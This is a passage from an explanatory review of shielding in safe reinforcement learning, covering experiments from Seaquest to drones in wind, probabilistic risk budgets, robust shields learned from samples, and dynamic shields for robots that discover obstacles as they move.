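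In *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The agent learned from screen images, but the shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the game's simulator. The shielded agent obeyed both rules and scored about the same as the unshielded one. This is good evidence that a small shield can control a large neural network, but a shield on a real submarine would have to rely on instruments instead of a simulator.

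The water tank experiment compared Q-learning with SARSA, a related method that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Both methods found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

Georgescu and colleagues got a larger effect in their version of *Seaquest*, which uses up oxygen faster than the original. After 10 million steps, an unshielded agent had an average training score of 142, and its oxygen lasted in only 19 per cent of episodes. With each of four shields, agents scored between 224 and 377 and never ran out. The crudest shield, which was based on the oxygen level but not the depth, produced the highest score. Two methods that train the agent to respect a limit on violations, without blocking actions, also kept it from running out of oxygen. But those agents learned to stay safe by doing very little, and scored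 only about 20.

### Agents that see only part of their environment

In all these experiments, the shield had all the relevant information about the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that don't know exactly where they or their opponents are. Its shield tracks the belief support, the set of all states the environment could be in given the observations and actions so far. The shield allows an action only if, from every belief support that might result, the agent can still avoid disaster and reach its goal with certainty. Computing this requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

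The tests used six small environments, including a maze with hidden traps, a rover with limited fuel and a pursuit by a faster robot. Most of the reward came only at the end of the task. Such sparse rewards make learning hard because the agent may wander for a long time before getting any sign that it is doing well. In *Avoid*, where patrolling robots guard the way to the goal, the unshielded agent learned to sit in a corner until the episode ended. It lost 1 point on each of 100 steps, for a total of −100, while the best policy earned 991.

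A shield helps by keeping the agent alive long enough to find the reward. In the maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also says that agents learn faster under sparse rewards because shielded episodes last longer. It adds that the shield sets no upper limit on how long the agent takes to reach the goal.

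Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent in the maze its observations, the belief support and the shield's list of allowed actions, but left it free to ignore the list. It learned far more slowly than a shielded agent that received only the observations. But when they made the environments fully observable, the same learning algorithm quickly found the best policy even without a shield.

They also tried withdrawing the shield after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes, either all at once or by applying it with a gradually falling probability. The table gives the number of violations, with at most one possible per episode, averaged over the six environments.

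| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63 per cent of training episodes ended in a violation. The agent that lost its shield suddenly had come to rely on it and then had to learn from its own mistakes. Phasing the shield out worked far better, though there were still five violations, because the agent received occasional penalties while the shield prevented most of the damage. Carr and colleagues suggest phasing out a shield when it is too cautious and the states it guards against are unfortunate rather than dangerous.

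### A shield in a few lines of Python

Until recently, anyone repeating such experiments had to connect the shield to the learning algorithm by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes tools that Pranger and Könighofer released in June 2026 to make this easier. One of them, TempestPy, is a Python library that computes a shield with the existing program Tempest and wraps it around any environment that follows Gymnasium, a common programming standard for RL. At each step, the wrapper passes a list of true and false values to the learning algorithm if it is using a pre-shield, or replaces the agent's action if it is using a post-shield.

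The user still has to supply a model of the environment. Minigrid Safe, a set of grid worlds with slippery floors, controls that stick and moving adversaries, was built to provide examples. The software writes the model for each grid automatically, so the model matches the environment by construction.

They trained agents in two of these worlds, with five runs per setting. In the first, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south. It gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. Their shields allowed an action only if the risk of ending up in the lava was at most 0.01 or 0.001. With either shield, the agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. A few falls are expected because these shields permit a small risk. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling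 in throughout training.

In the other world, the agent had to reach the goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary, and it lost 0.01 points for each step. The shield allowed no risk, even if the adversary made the worst possible move. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low.

Pranger and Könighofer designed both worlds to demonstrate shielding, so the results may overstate how well it works. Tempest also must list each state of the model individually, which limits it to small environments.

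### When a shield helps little or does harm

A shield can't speed up learning much if the agent would rarely have done anything dangerous. In Carr and colleagues' pursuit environment, the shield mostly blocked moves with a very low chance of a collision, and the agent often had an equally good alternative. The shielded agent learned only slightly faster than the unshielded one. Even with the shield, an agent moving at random reached the exit in only 8 per cent of episodes, compared with about 1 per cent without it.

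Oh and colleagues found a similar contrast with a simulated car. In one task, the car earned points for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall, so seeking reward pushed it towards the wall. The best filter made learning much faster and raised the final return. In the other task, the car had to reach a fixed goal among pillars, and a direct route was already safe from many starting points. There, that filter sped up learning much less. It prevented every violation in both tasks by simulating each proposed action and checking that the car could still stop safely afterwards.

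A rule can also help the agent learn its task. In Georgescu and colleagues' mine, high water reduces the reward. A shield that enforced only the rule to pump when the water is high raised the average training reward from −883 to −816, and agents whose shields included this rule learned faster. A shield that enforced only the ban on pumping near methane barely changed the reward, which averaged −882.

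When the best policy involves risk, a shield can reduce the reward. Carr and colleagues' rover had to cross a grid without running out of fuel, although its movements were uncertain. The shield made the rover turn back and refuel just before it might stray too far from a fuel station. An unshielded rover often took that risk and reached the goal in under 13 steps. In very short episodes it outperformed the shielded rover, which never had time to arrive. The difference disappeared in longer episodes, where the shielded rover could keep trying until it was lucky.

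*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a restrictive shield may also keep the agent from seeing states that would help it to generalise. A post-shield's choice of replacement actions can make this worse. If it always substitutes the same emergency action, such as braking, the agent gets a lot of experience of braking and little of anything else. Substituting a random safe action spreads the experience more evenly but makes it harder for the agent to carry out a plan. The review recommends a replacement close to the agent's own choice, or the agent's second-best action.

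Penalties for corrected actions led to worse paths in Alshiekh and colleagues' larger grid, but they improved learning in two control tasks studied by Krasowski and colleagues, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small quadrotor aircraft. This may be because an action that nearly topples a pendulum is bad for the task as well as unsafe, so penalising it also helps the agent learn the task. In a grid with an opponent in the middle, the shortest path may run close to danger, and a penalty may drive the agent away from that path. In the two control tasks, replacing unsafe actions worked better on average than masking them or substituting the nearest safe action.

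There is also a more technical problem with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy $\pi$ directly to make rewarding actions more likely. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, explain that a shield can lead these methods to a suboptimal policy even when it classifies every action correctly. The actions come from the shielded policy $\pi^+$, but a common form of the update adjusts $\pi$ as if it had chosen them itself:

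$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi^+_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy and $\Psi_t$ for an estimate of the return. Suppose the unshielded policy would accelerate towards an obstacle with probability 0.9 and brake with probability 0.1. The shield always makes the agent brake, but the update treats braking as an action chosen with probability 0.1. Learning from another policy's actions can work only if that policy sometimes takes every action the learner might take, and a shielded policy never takes the unsafe ones.

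Replacing $\pi$ with $\pi^+$ in the formula fixes this, because the update then adjusts the policy the agent actually follows. The learner needs the rescaled probabilities of all the allowed actions, which it can calculate from a pre-shield's list of allowed actions but not from a post-shield that returns only a single replacement action.

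## The delivery drone: worst-case shields and shields that allow a small risk

The water tank's shield allows no risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests the same approach on its delivery drone in two demonstrations. A zero-risk shield works very well in one, but in the other it forces the drone into a long detour, and shields that accept a small chance of a crash do better.

### A second drone as the opponent

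In the first demonstration, the learning agent flies a drone to a target on a grid with buildings, which it shares with a second drone. Könighofer and her co-authors modelled the second drone as an opponent that tries to cause a collision, so the shield works however that drone flies. They used a pre-shield and trained the agent with a masked version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The agent gained reward for reaching the target and lost some for a collision and a little for every step.

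The results are averages over five runs of about 120,000 steps. The shielded agent never collided with anything and quickly learned to deliver its parcel. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but took several times as long. The review plots its collisions during training on a scale that runs to 1,500. The shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the second drone, so the agent only had to learn the way to the target.

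### When no action is safe

The same worst-case reasoning becomes a problem once there is wind. In the safety game, the environment player can send a gust at every step, however unlikely that is. In cell 4A, flying east always hits a building, and flying north hits one if there is a gust. Those are the only two moves, so 4A is a losing state. The backward computation then also rules out cells two and three steps from a crash, and in a narrow street it may leave no winning cells.

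Faulty equipment has a more drastic effect. If the model allows the steering to fail at any step, the environment player can make it fail at every step, and no action the drone takes is safe. Leaving faults out of the model would be too optimistic. The review's compromise is to give each fault a probability and keep the overall probability of disaster low.

### A limit on the risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues introduced shields that work this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). As Heck, Macák and colleagues explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), the original version blocked any action that increased the probability of disaster by more than a set factor compared with the safest action available. The review uses a fixed limit ε instead. A probabilistic shield allows an action if, provided the agent acts as safely as possible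 afterwards, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps is at most ε.

The horizon $h$ is finite because a small risk at each step becomes a near certainty over enough steps. If an engine has an unavoidable 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, the probability of a failure is 2 per cent over 20 steps, 63 per cent over 1,000 steps and 100 per cent over an unlimited time. Without a finite horizon, the shield would have to block every action. The designer can set $h$ to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the duration of an emergency procedure.

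Let $x_{s,h}$ be the least achievable probability of disaster within $h$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already unsafe. For any other state, $x_{s,0}=0$, and

$$x_{s,h}=\min_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{s',h-1}$$

The sum is the risk of a single action, and the shield compares this risk with ε. The minimum is the risk of the safest action. Computing time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

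As an exercise, suppose the drone is in cell 3A and can only fly north or east. The wind pushes it off course with probability 0.05, and the building to the east fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C.

1. With one step to go, flying north from 4A risks a gust into 5B, and flying east means a certain crash. So $x_{4A,1}=0.05$. For the same reason, $x_{4B,1}=0.05$.
2. Nothing can go wrong within one step of 3B, so $x_{3B,1}=0$.
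3. With two steps to go, flying north from 3A leads to 3B with probability 0.95 and to 4B with probability 0.05. The risk is $0.95\times 0+0.05\times 0.05=0.0025$.
4. Flying east from 3A leads to 4A or 4B, and the risk is $0.95\times 0.05+0.05\times 0.05=0.05$.

The lowest achievable risk in 3A is therefore 0.0025, or 1 in 400. The shield allows both moves with ε = 0.05 and only north with ε = 0.03. With ε = 0, it allows neither, like a worst-case shield.

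A drone may still end up in a state where every action exceeds the limit, for example after a gust. As a fallback, the review suggests either taking a fixed emergency action, such as landing, or allowing only the safest action available.

### Flying in the wind

In the second demonstration, the drone has to deliver a parcel without hitting a building. Each cell has its own wind direction, and at each step the wind has a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone. The shields had a horizon of 20 steps and limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Training lasted about 400,000 steps.

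| Shield | Route learned | Learning and reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | The shortest and narrowest, with a relatively high risk of a crash | Slower and lower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | Fastest learning and highest reward |
| ε = 0 | The longest, all the way round the building | Lower final reward |

The lower the limit, the fewer crashes there were during training.

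The two lower rewards have different causes. The shield with ε = 0 blocked the passage between the buildings, so the agent couldn't learn to use it however long it trained. The unshielded agent could have flown any of the routes, so it must have earned less because it settled on the risky shortcut during training and didn't find the better route in the time it had. The shield that allowed a small risk worked best here because it blocked the worst routes and left the good ones available.

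### How permitted risks add up

The shield applies the limit ε = 0.05 separately at each step, so it doesn't guarantee that the drone will crash on at most 5 per cent of its flights.

The review demonstrates the problem with a chain of four steps. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which carries some risk. Let the risk of B be 0.06 and the limit 0.1. At the first step, the shield allows B, since the agent can choose A from then on and keep the total risk at 0.06. If the agent survives, the same calculation gives the same result at the second step, and again at the third and fourth. An agent that takes B every time has the following probability of disaster:

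$$1-0.94^{1}=0.06,\qquad 1-0.94^{2}\approx 0.116,\qquad 1-0.94^{4}\approx 0.219$$

The second use of B takes the total risk over the limit, and the fourth takes it to more than twice the limit. In the review's own version, B has a risk of 0.1, and four uses give a total risk of about 0.344. On a longer mission, a drone that took a new 5 per cent risk at each of 20 steps would have a 64 per cent chance of crashing.

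The review considers three rules for an agent that has reached the second step:

- Allow B, because the agent can still keep the risk from here on within the limit. This is the rule the review adopts.
- Allow B only if the agent did not take it at the first step. This is how "permissive policies", a related approach, work. The review objects that they tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of past risks even when nothing went wrong.
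- Never allow B. In this chain the agent can always take A instead, but in other environments the same strictness can leave no allowed actions even though safe policies exist.

Whether past risks should count depends on what the limit is for. If an aviation authority accepts a 10 per cent risk per flight, it means the probability at take-off, and under the first rule that probability can reach 22 per cent. The first rule makes sense for someone who only wants to keep the drone out of situations that are already too dangerous to escape, because a drone that took a risk and survived is in exactly the same position as one that never took it.

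### Keeping the total within the limit

One way to bound the total risk is to divide it among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a shield that can hand control to a backup policy, gives each step $t$ a budget $\epsilon_t$. The shield allows the agent's action only if the backup policy can keep the subsequent risk below $\epsilon_t$. If the budgets add up to at most ε, the total risk is also at most ε, because the probability that at least one of several accidents happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. But the designer has to divide up the budget before knowing where the agent will need it. Splitting 0.1 equally over four steps gives each step 0.025, so the agent can never take B. Giving 0.07 to the first step and 0.01 to each of the others allows B only at the first step.

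Heck and colleagues define an "optimistic" shield that instead keeps a running total of how much riskier each choice was than the safest one, multiplied by the probability of reaching that choice. In the chain, the first B adds 0.06. The second would add $0.94\times 0.06=0.0564$, bringing the total to 0.1164, so the shield blocks it.

This works in the chain but not where paths branch. Suppose the wind carries a drone to the left or the right of a tower with equal probability. On each side, the drone can take a safe action or a fatal one, which always ends in a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5, so a drone that would crash on only one side is within the limit, but one that would crash on both is not. On the left, the optimistic shield adds $0.5\times 1=0.5$ and allows the fatal action. It does the same on the right, so a drone that always picks the fatal action is certain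 to crash.

Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. When the drone is on the left, the shield has no information about what the drone would have done on the right. If the shield allows the fatal action on both sides, it fails to keep every policy within the limit. If it blocks the action on one side, it interferes with a drone that would have taken the risk only there. This conflict doesn't arise when the limit is zero, which is why the water tank's shield could be both correct and minimally interfering.

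They also define a "pessimistic" shield, which assumes the worst about the paths not taken. It is safe, but in their tests it was as restrictive as a shield that allows no avoidable risk. A less restrictive alternative starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the agent's proposed choices one by one and permits those that keep the worst case within the limit. The agent can use newly permitted choices only from the next episode. If the shield updated during an episode, it could permit the left branch on one flight and the right branch on another, and the guarantee would fail.

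One test used a drone on a map of 13 by 8 cells. An agent trained only for reward crashed with a probability of 0.240. With a risk limit of 0.2, an older type of shield, which compares each action with the safest one, allowed every action, so the probability stayed at 0.240. The shield that updates after each episode reduced it to 0.160 and allowed 54 per cent of the agent's choices. A shield that allowed no avoidable risk reduced it to zero but allowed only 21 per cent of the choices. When the agent moved at random and the limit was 0.01, the older shield let the risk reach 0.052, about five times the limit.

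### Letting the agent manage its own risk budget

Another solution is to have the agent commit itself before the wind determines which way it goes. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) does this by adding a number to the state, a technique known as state augmentation. Each state of the new process is a pair $(s,q)$, where $q$ is the greatest probability of disaster the agent is still allowed. The paper calls $q$ a safety level, but it works like a budget that starts at the overall limit $p$.

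Before training, they use interval iteration to compute an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the least achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. Ordinary value iteration, which repeats the recursion above until the numbers settle, only approaches the true value from below, so stopping early would make the environment look safer than it is.

At each step, the agent chooses a probability $v_a$ for every action and a budget $\alpha(s')$ for every possible next state. The shield accepts only choices that satisfy

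$$\sum_{a}v_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{for every } s'$$

The first condition means the average budget cannot grow. The second means the agent can't give a state a budget below the unavoidable risk there. An unsafe state has $\beta=1$, so the agent must give it a budget of 1. The agent always has an acceptable choice, because it can take the safest action and set every budget to $\beta$.

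In the four-step chain, the agent starts with a budget of $q=0.1$. If it takes B, it must set aside 0.06 for the disaster, which leaves a budget of at most $(0.1-0.06)/0.94\approx 0.043$ if it survives. That is too little to take B again with certainty, but the agent can randomize, taking B with probability up to 0.71 and A otherwise. A probability of 0.71 uses the whole remaining budget. If the agent takes A first, it can carry the full 0.1 forward.

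At the tower, the agent has a budget of 0.5 and must divide it between left and right before the wind blows. It can give 1 to the left and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each, but it can't give 1 to both. The impossibility result doesn't apply because the agent has supplied the information that an ordinary shield lacks.

The main theorem is that any policy that bases its choices on the current pair $(s,q)$ reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $p$. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Within zero steps, the probability of disaster from any safe state is 0, which is no more than $q$. If the probability of disaster within $n$ steps is never more than the budget, then the probability within $n+1$ steps is at most the average of the next budgets, which is at most $q$ by the first condition. The bound holds for every $n$, so it holds for an unlimited time. A corollary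 extends the result to the original environment, where the agent has to remember its remaining budget.

A second theorem concerns reward. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy in the augmented process earns as much reward as the best policy that keeps the risk within $p$. If $\beta$ is only an upper bound, the reward approaches that optimum as the bound tightens, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below $p$.

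The guarantee also holds during training, but for each episode separately. With $p=0.01$, there could be around 100 accidents in 10,000 training episodes. Because the guarantee has no horizon, $\beta$ would be 1 for the engine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure at every step, and no useful limit would be achievable unless the model included the end of the flight.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method with PPO in several small environments. In two grid worlds, the agent had to reach a coloured zone without hitting a bomb, with a risk limit of 0.05. In two others, it had to get past lava, with a limit of 0.01. In a media-streaming task, it had to keep a data buffer from running empty. Using the fast connection for more than half of the 40 steps counted as unsafe, and the limit was 0.001. The largest test was a version of *Pac-Man* with one ghost. Its safety model had more than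 100,000 states, even without the coins.

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. It reached or nearly reached the highest possible reward in the bomb and lava worlds. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in the lava worlds. There, the unshielded agent immediately learned to go straight ahead, while the shielded one had to find a bridge or a way round.

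Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also compared shielding with two methods that learn to respect a limit but don't block actions. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight of a penalty during training, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update of the policy. Both seemed to learn the constraint, but the shielded agent earned much more reward. This might be because these methods learn slowly when the limit is very tight, so the researchers repeated some of the tests with a limit of 0.5 and three runs each. CPO then found the best policy in the simpler bomb world and the streaming task, though far more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian still failed in both.

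The shield had one advantage in this comparison because its designers gave it the exact probabilities of everything that matters to safety, while the other two methods had to learn from experience. These probabilities are rarely known for real drones, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each one with a range of possible values.

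## Shields where the environment's model is unknown, changing or continuous

The shields described so far all came from a finite model that their designers assumed was correct. One objection is that anyone with a correct model hardly needs learning, because a planning algorithm could combine the model with the rewards and compute the best safe policy directly.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replies that the shield's model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. A drone's shield needs to model the buildings and the wind, but not the temperature or the parcel's destination. This can make the model much smaller. The safety model for *Pac-Man* in the previous section had more than 100,000 states without the coins. Including 50 coins, each either eaten or not, could multiply that number by up to $2^{50}$, or about a million billion. A program can use the small model to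 compute how to avoid the ghost, and the agent can learn the rest.

The reply is weaker where safety depends on many variables. Könighofer and her co-authors put the current limit at billions of states and add that real applications may require far more. Each variable multiplies the number of states, so the positions and speeds of a few other road users would exceed the limit.

The reply also leaves open where the smaller model comes from. The tools in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generate it for simulated grid worlds, but nobody can generate a model of a real street that way. Several recent systems are therefore designed to work without part of the exact finite model, such as the probabilities, a rule fixed in advance or the finite set of states.

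### Learning the probabilities during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, assumes that the designers know which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. While the agent trains, the system counts the outcomes of every action. It periodically estimates the probabilities from these counts and computes a new shield.

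Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the probabilities. The simplest gives a single number for each probability and, with their settings, adds nine imaginary observations of each possible outcome to the real ones. If the wind has blown a drone off course on 2 of 20 flights, the estimate is 11/38, or 29 per cent, instead of 10 per cent. If it has done so on 200 of 2,000 flights, the estimate is 10.4 per cent.

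The other two methods give a range for each probability, which narrows as data come in. A "robust" shield uses the worst values in the ranges and an "optimistic" one uses the best. If the risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

By default, the shield is robust. It allows an action if the agent can then keep the risk of a violation within 100 steps to at most 5 per cent. If no action qualifies, it allows every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. Early in training, the ranges are so wide that the robust shield uses this fallback most of the time.

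The default system has no proven guarantee after any finite amount of data. All three estimates approach the true probabilities if the agent experiences every transition often enough. But only one method gives ranges that contain all the true values with a stated confidence, which was set to 90 per cent in the tests. Even with that method, the shield does not fully protect the agent during training, because the agent sometimes ignores it on purpose.

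A robust shield can hinder its own improvement by blocking a harmless action merely because the agent has rarely tried it. The agent then never collects the data that would show the action to be harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent's random exploratory actions, which make up 5 per cent of steps, bypass the shield, although any of them could cause an accident. When the researchers made exploration obey the shield as well, the agent tended to stop trying new actions once the shield had accepted one route. As a result, it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

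All five environments are small simulations. In one, an aircraft avoids another plane that climbs and descends at random. In the others, an ant walks round a predator, an agent crosses a field of sinkholes, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. The table shows the final policy's average reward and probability of an unsafe episode, over 100 training runs, for three intervals between shield updates.

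| Environment (states) | Every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 (default) | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (1,665) | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Ant and predator (400) | −10.74; 9.7% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes (400) | 78.71; 5.4% | 57.05; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Two roads (202) | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% |
| Gravity well (2,000) | −2.32; 0.0% | 8.27; 3.9% | 12.92; 8.2% |

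No interval is best in every environment. Shielding clearly helps in the last two. Without a shield, the agent took the dangerous road, which led to an unsafe episode 40.1 per cent of the time, and it had a 99.2 per cent chance of crashing near the gravity well. A shield computed from the true probabilities cut the risk at the gravity well to 4.5 per cent, with a reward of 19.86. The default learned shield was about as safe, but its reward was less than half as high.

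In the aircraft environment, the final policy exceeded the 5 per cent figure. The other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, so the shield was still relying mostly on its fallback. The agent had also settled early on a mediocre route. It had tried that route often, so the ranges there were narrow, and the robust shield kept the agent on it because it looked safer than alternatives the agent had barely tried.

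The shield also has to look far enough ahead. Each of the two roads takes 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road, and the risk was 40.1 per cent, the same as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road. A designer therefore has to know how long a danger can take to appear, even if the system learns how likely the danger is.

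### Why a changing shield breaks the convergence argument

The usual convergence argument treats the shield and the environment as one Markov decision process, in which the same action in the same state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state. If the shield changes after episode 1,000, it may block an action that used to be available or replace it with a different one. The agent then faces a new process with estimates it learned from the old one.

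Suppose the agent has learned that entering a corridor brings a return of 8. The new shield blocks the best move inside the corridor, so the agent can now get at most 3. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Brorholt and colleagues used, the agent's estimate is still about 4.7 after ten more visits. The agent may keep choosing the corridor over a better option until the estimate has fallen far enough.

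The experiments showed this effect in three of the five environments. The reward dropped at the first update, when the shield changes most, and recovered as the agent adapted. If the updates stop, the convergence argument applies from then on, though the old estimates are a poor starting point. While the updates continue, the agent's choices determine which data it collects, and the data determine the next shield, so the sequence of environments the agent faces depends partly on its own learning.

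### Measuring first, then planning for the worst

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by finishing the measurements before training begins. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and their co-authors assume access to a simulator, or to existing data, from which they can sample the outcome of every action in every state. They need to sample only the part of the environment that is relevant to the rule. They compute one shield from the results and keep it fixed during training.

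Each transition is given a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. If 5 of 100 sampled flights met a gust, the 95 per cent interval for the probability of a gust runs from 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. With 50 gusts in 1,000 flights, it narrows to between 3.7 and 6.5 per cent. All the intervals have to be right at once, so each needs a much higher confidence level than the whole set. With 1,000 uncertain transitions and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each interval must hold with 99.995 per cent confidence, which makes it wider.

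Samples alone can't prove that something never happens. A gust that never occurred in 1,000 flights may just be rare. The designers must therefore either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for any that exist. Suppose that minimum is 1 per cent. If an action led to the same cell in all of 1,000 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of that outcome starts at about 99.6 per cent. Any other outcome would then have a probability of at most about 0.4 per cent, which is below the minimum, so the designers can rule it out at that confidence level.

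The result is a robust MDP, in which every action has a set of possible probability distributions $\mathcal P(s,a)$ instead of a single one. The shield extends the risk budgets that Hamel-De le Court had used with known probabilities. With $q$, $v_a$ and $\alpha$ as before, the average of the new budgets must now stay within $q$ even under the worst distribution in the set:

$$\sum_a v_a\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\alpha(s')\le q$$

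At the tower in the earlier example, a drone with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right. If the probability of going left could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, instead of exactly 0.5, that choice might use 0.6 on average, which exceeds the budget, so the shield rejects it. If the drone assigns 0 to the right, it can assign at most 0.83 to the left. Assigning 0.5 to both is still allowed, because the average is then 0.5 whatever the probability of going left.

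The guarantee involves two probabilities. With a confidence of at least 0.95 in the learned intervals, every policy that obeys the shield violates the rule with probability at most $p$ in the real environment. The 0.95 refers to the sampled data, so if many teams each drew their own samples and built a shield, we would expect all the intervals to be correct for at least 95 per cent of them. The rest might have a shield that lets the risk exceed $p$, and they would have no way of telling. The $p$ limits the probability of a violation in an episode, both during and after training.

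Hamel-De le Court, Badings and their co-authors also prove that the best reward an agent can earn under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy as the intervals narrow and the risk computation becomes exact. This result requires additional assumptions, the most restrictive of which is that the history of simplified states and actions determines the full history of the environment.

The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. The robust shields were compared with ordinary shields, which were built from the most likely value of each probability and ignored the uncertainty. The ordinary shields often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety with small or medium samples. The robust shields met that level wherever they could be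 built. With few samples, they were overcautious, and in a slippery version of *Pac-Man* the probability intervals were too wide for any robust shield to exist. With enough data, the robust shields' rewards came close to those of a shield that used the true probabilities.

Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. A policy that breaks the rule in 5 per cent of episodes would complete 15 episodes without a violation almost half the time. The case for the robust shields therefore rests mainly on the proof. The ordinary shields' failures are more informative because they were common enough to appear in a small test.

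### Rules that change while the robot moves

Designers sometimes know how a robot moves but not which rule it will have to obey. For example, a robot exploring a building must avoid obstacles that it discovers only as it gets close to them. Each new obstacle changes the set of forbidden places, and there may not be enough time to compute a new shield.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, split the work into two parts. Their robot sees a square area around itself, divided into cells. Before the robot starts, they compute one small shield for each cell, assuming that the cell contains an obstacle. A grid of 20 by 20 cells therefore needs 400 shields, whereas a separate shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would require $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$.

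As the robot moves, the program picks out the shields for the cells that contain obstacles and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. An action that passes this check can still lead to a dead end. Suppose two shields both allow the robot to go straight ahead, but in the next cell one of them allows only a left turn and the other only a right turn. The robot would have no safe action there. The program therefore removes the move straight ahead as well, and keeps removing such moves until none of those left leads to a dead end.

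Corsi and colleagues prove that this gives the same shield as computing it from scratch. It is faster because the small shields have already ruled out many moves that the program would otherwise have to examine.

The robot must also avoid obstacles it can't see yet. The shield therefore doesn't let it cross the edge of the visible square, and allows only actions after which the robot can stay inside the square forever. After each step the robot sees a slightly different square, and a newly discovered obstacle may leave no room for a safe manoeuvre there. In that case the robot keeps using the previous shield, which can still keep it inside the old square, where it knows the positions of all the obstacles.

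The theorem is that every allowed action is certain to lead to a safe state in which the robot again has at least one allowed action. The proof assumes that the obstacles stand still, so it no longer applies if a person walks into the old square. It also assumes that the robot starts somewhere a shield exists and that its movements stay within the modelled limits, which include small disturbances to its position and heading.

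A grid laid over continuous positions, headings and controls replaces the exact finite model. Each cell's possible successors include everywhere the real robot could end up, so the shield is safe but may block some harmless actions. With a finer grid, the shield blocks fewer harmless actions but takes longer to compute. The preparation took about 3 minutes with the coarsest of three grids and 19 minutes with the finest, which has roughly four times as many cells. The program represents sets of cells as logical formulas, stored in binary decision diagrams, so it doesn't have to handle the cells one by one.

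In 70 randomly generated navigation tasks, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, which was up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. The model of the robot uses steps of 0.1 seconds, so a robot that needed a new shield at every step would often have to wait. The robot never collided with anything, as the proof guarantees, but it sometimes got stuck before reaching its goal.

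### Checking real-valued actions without a grid of states

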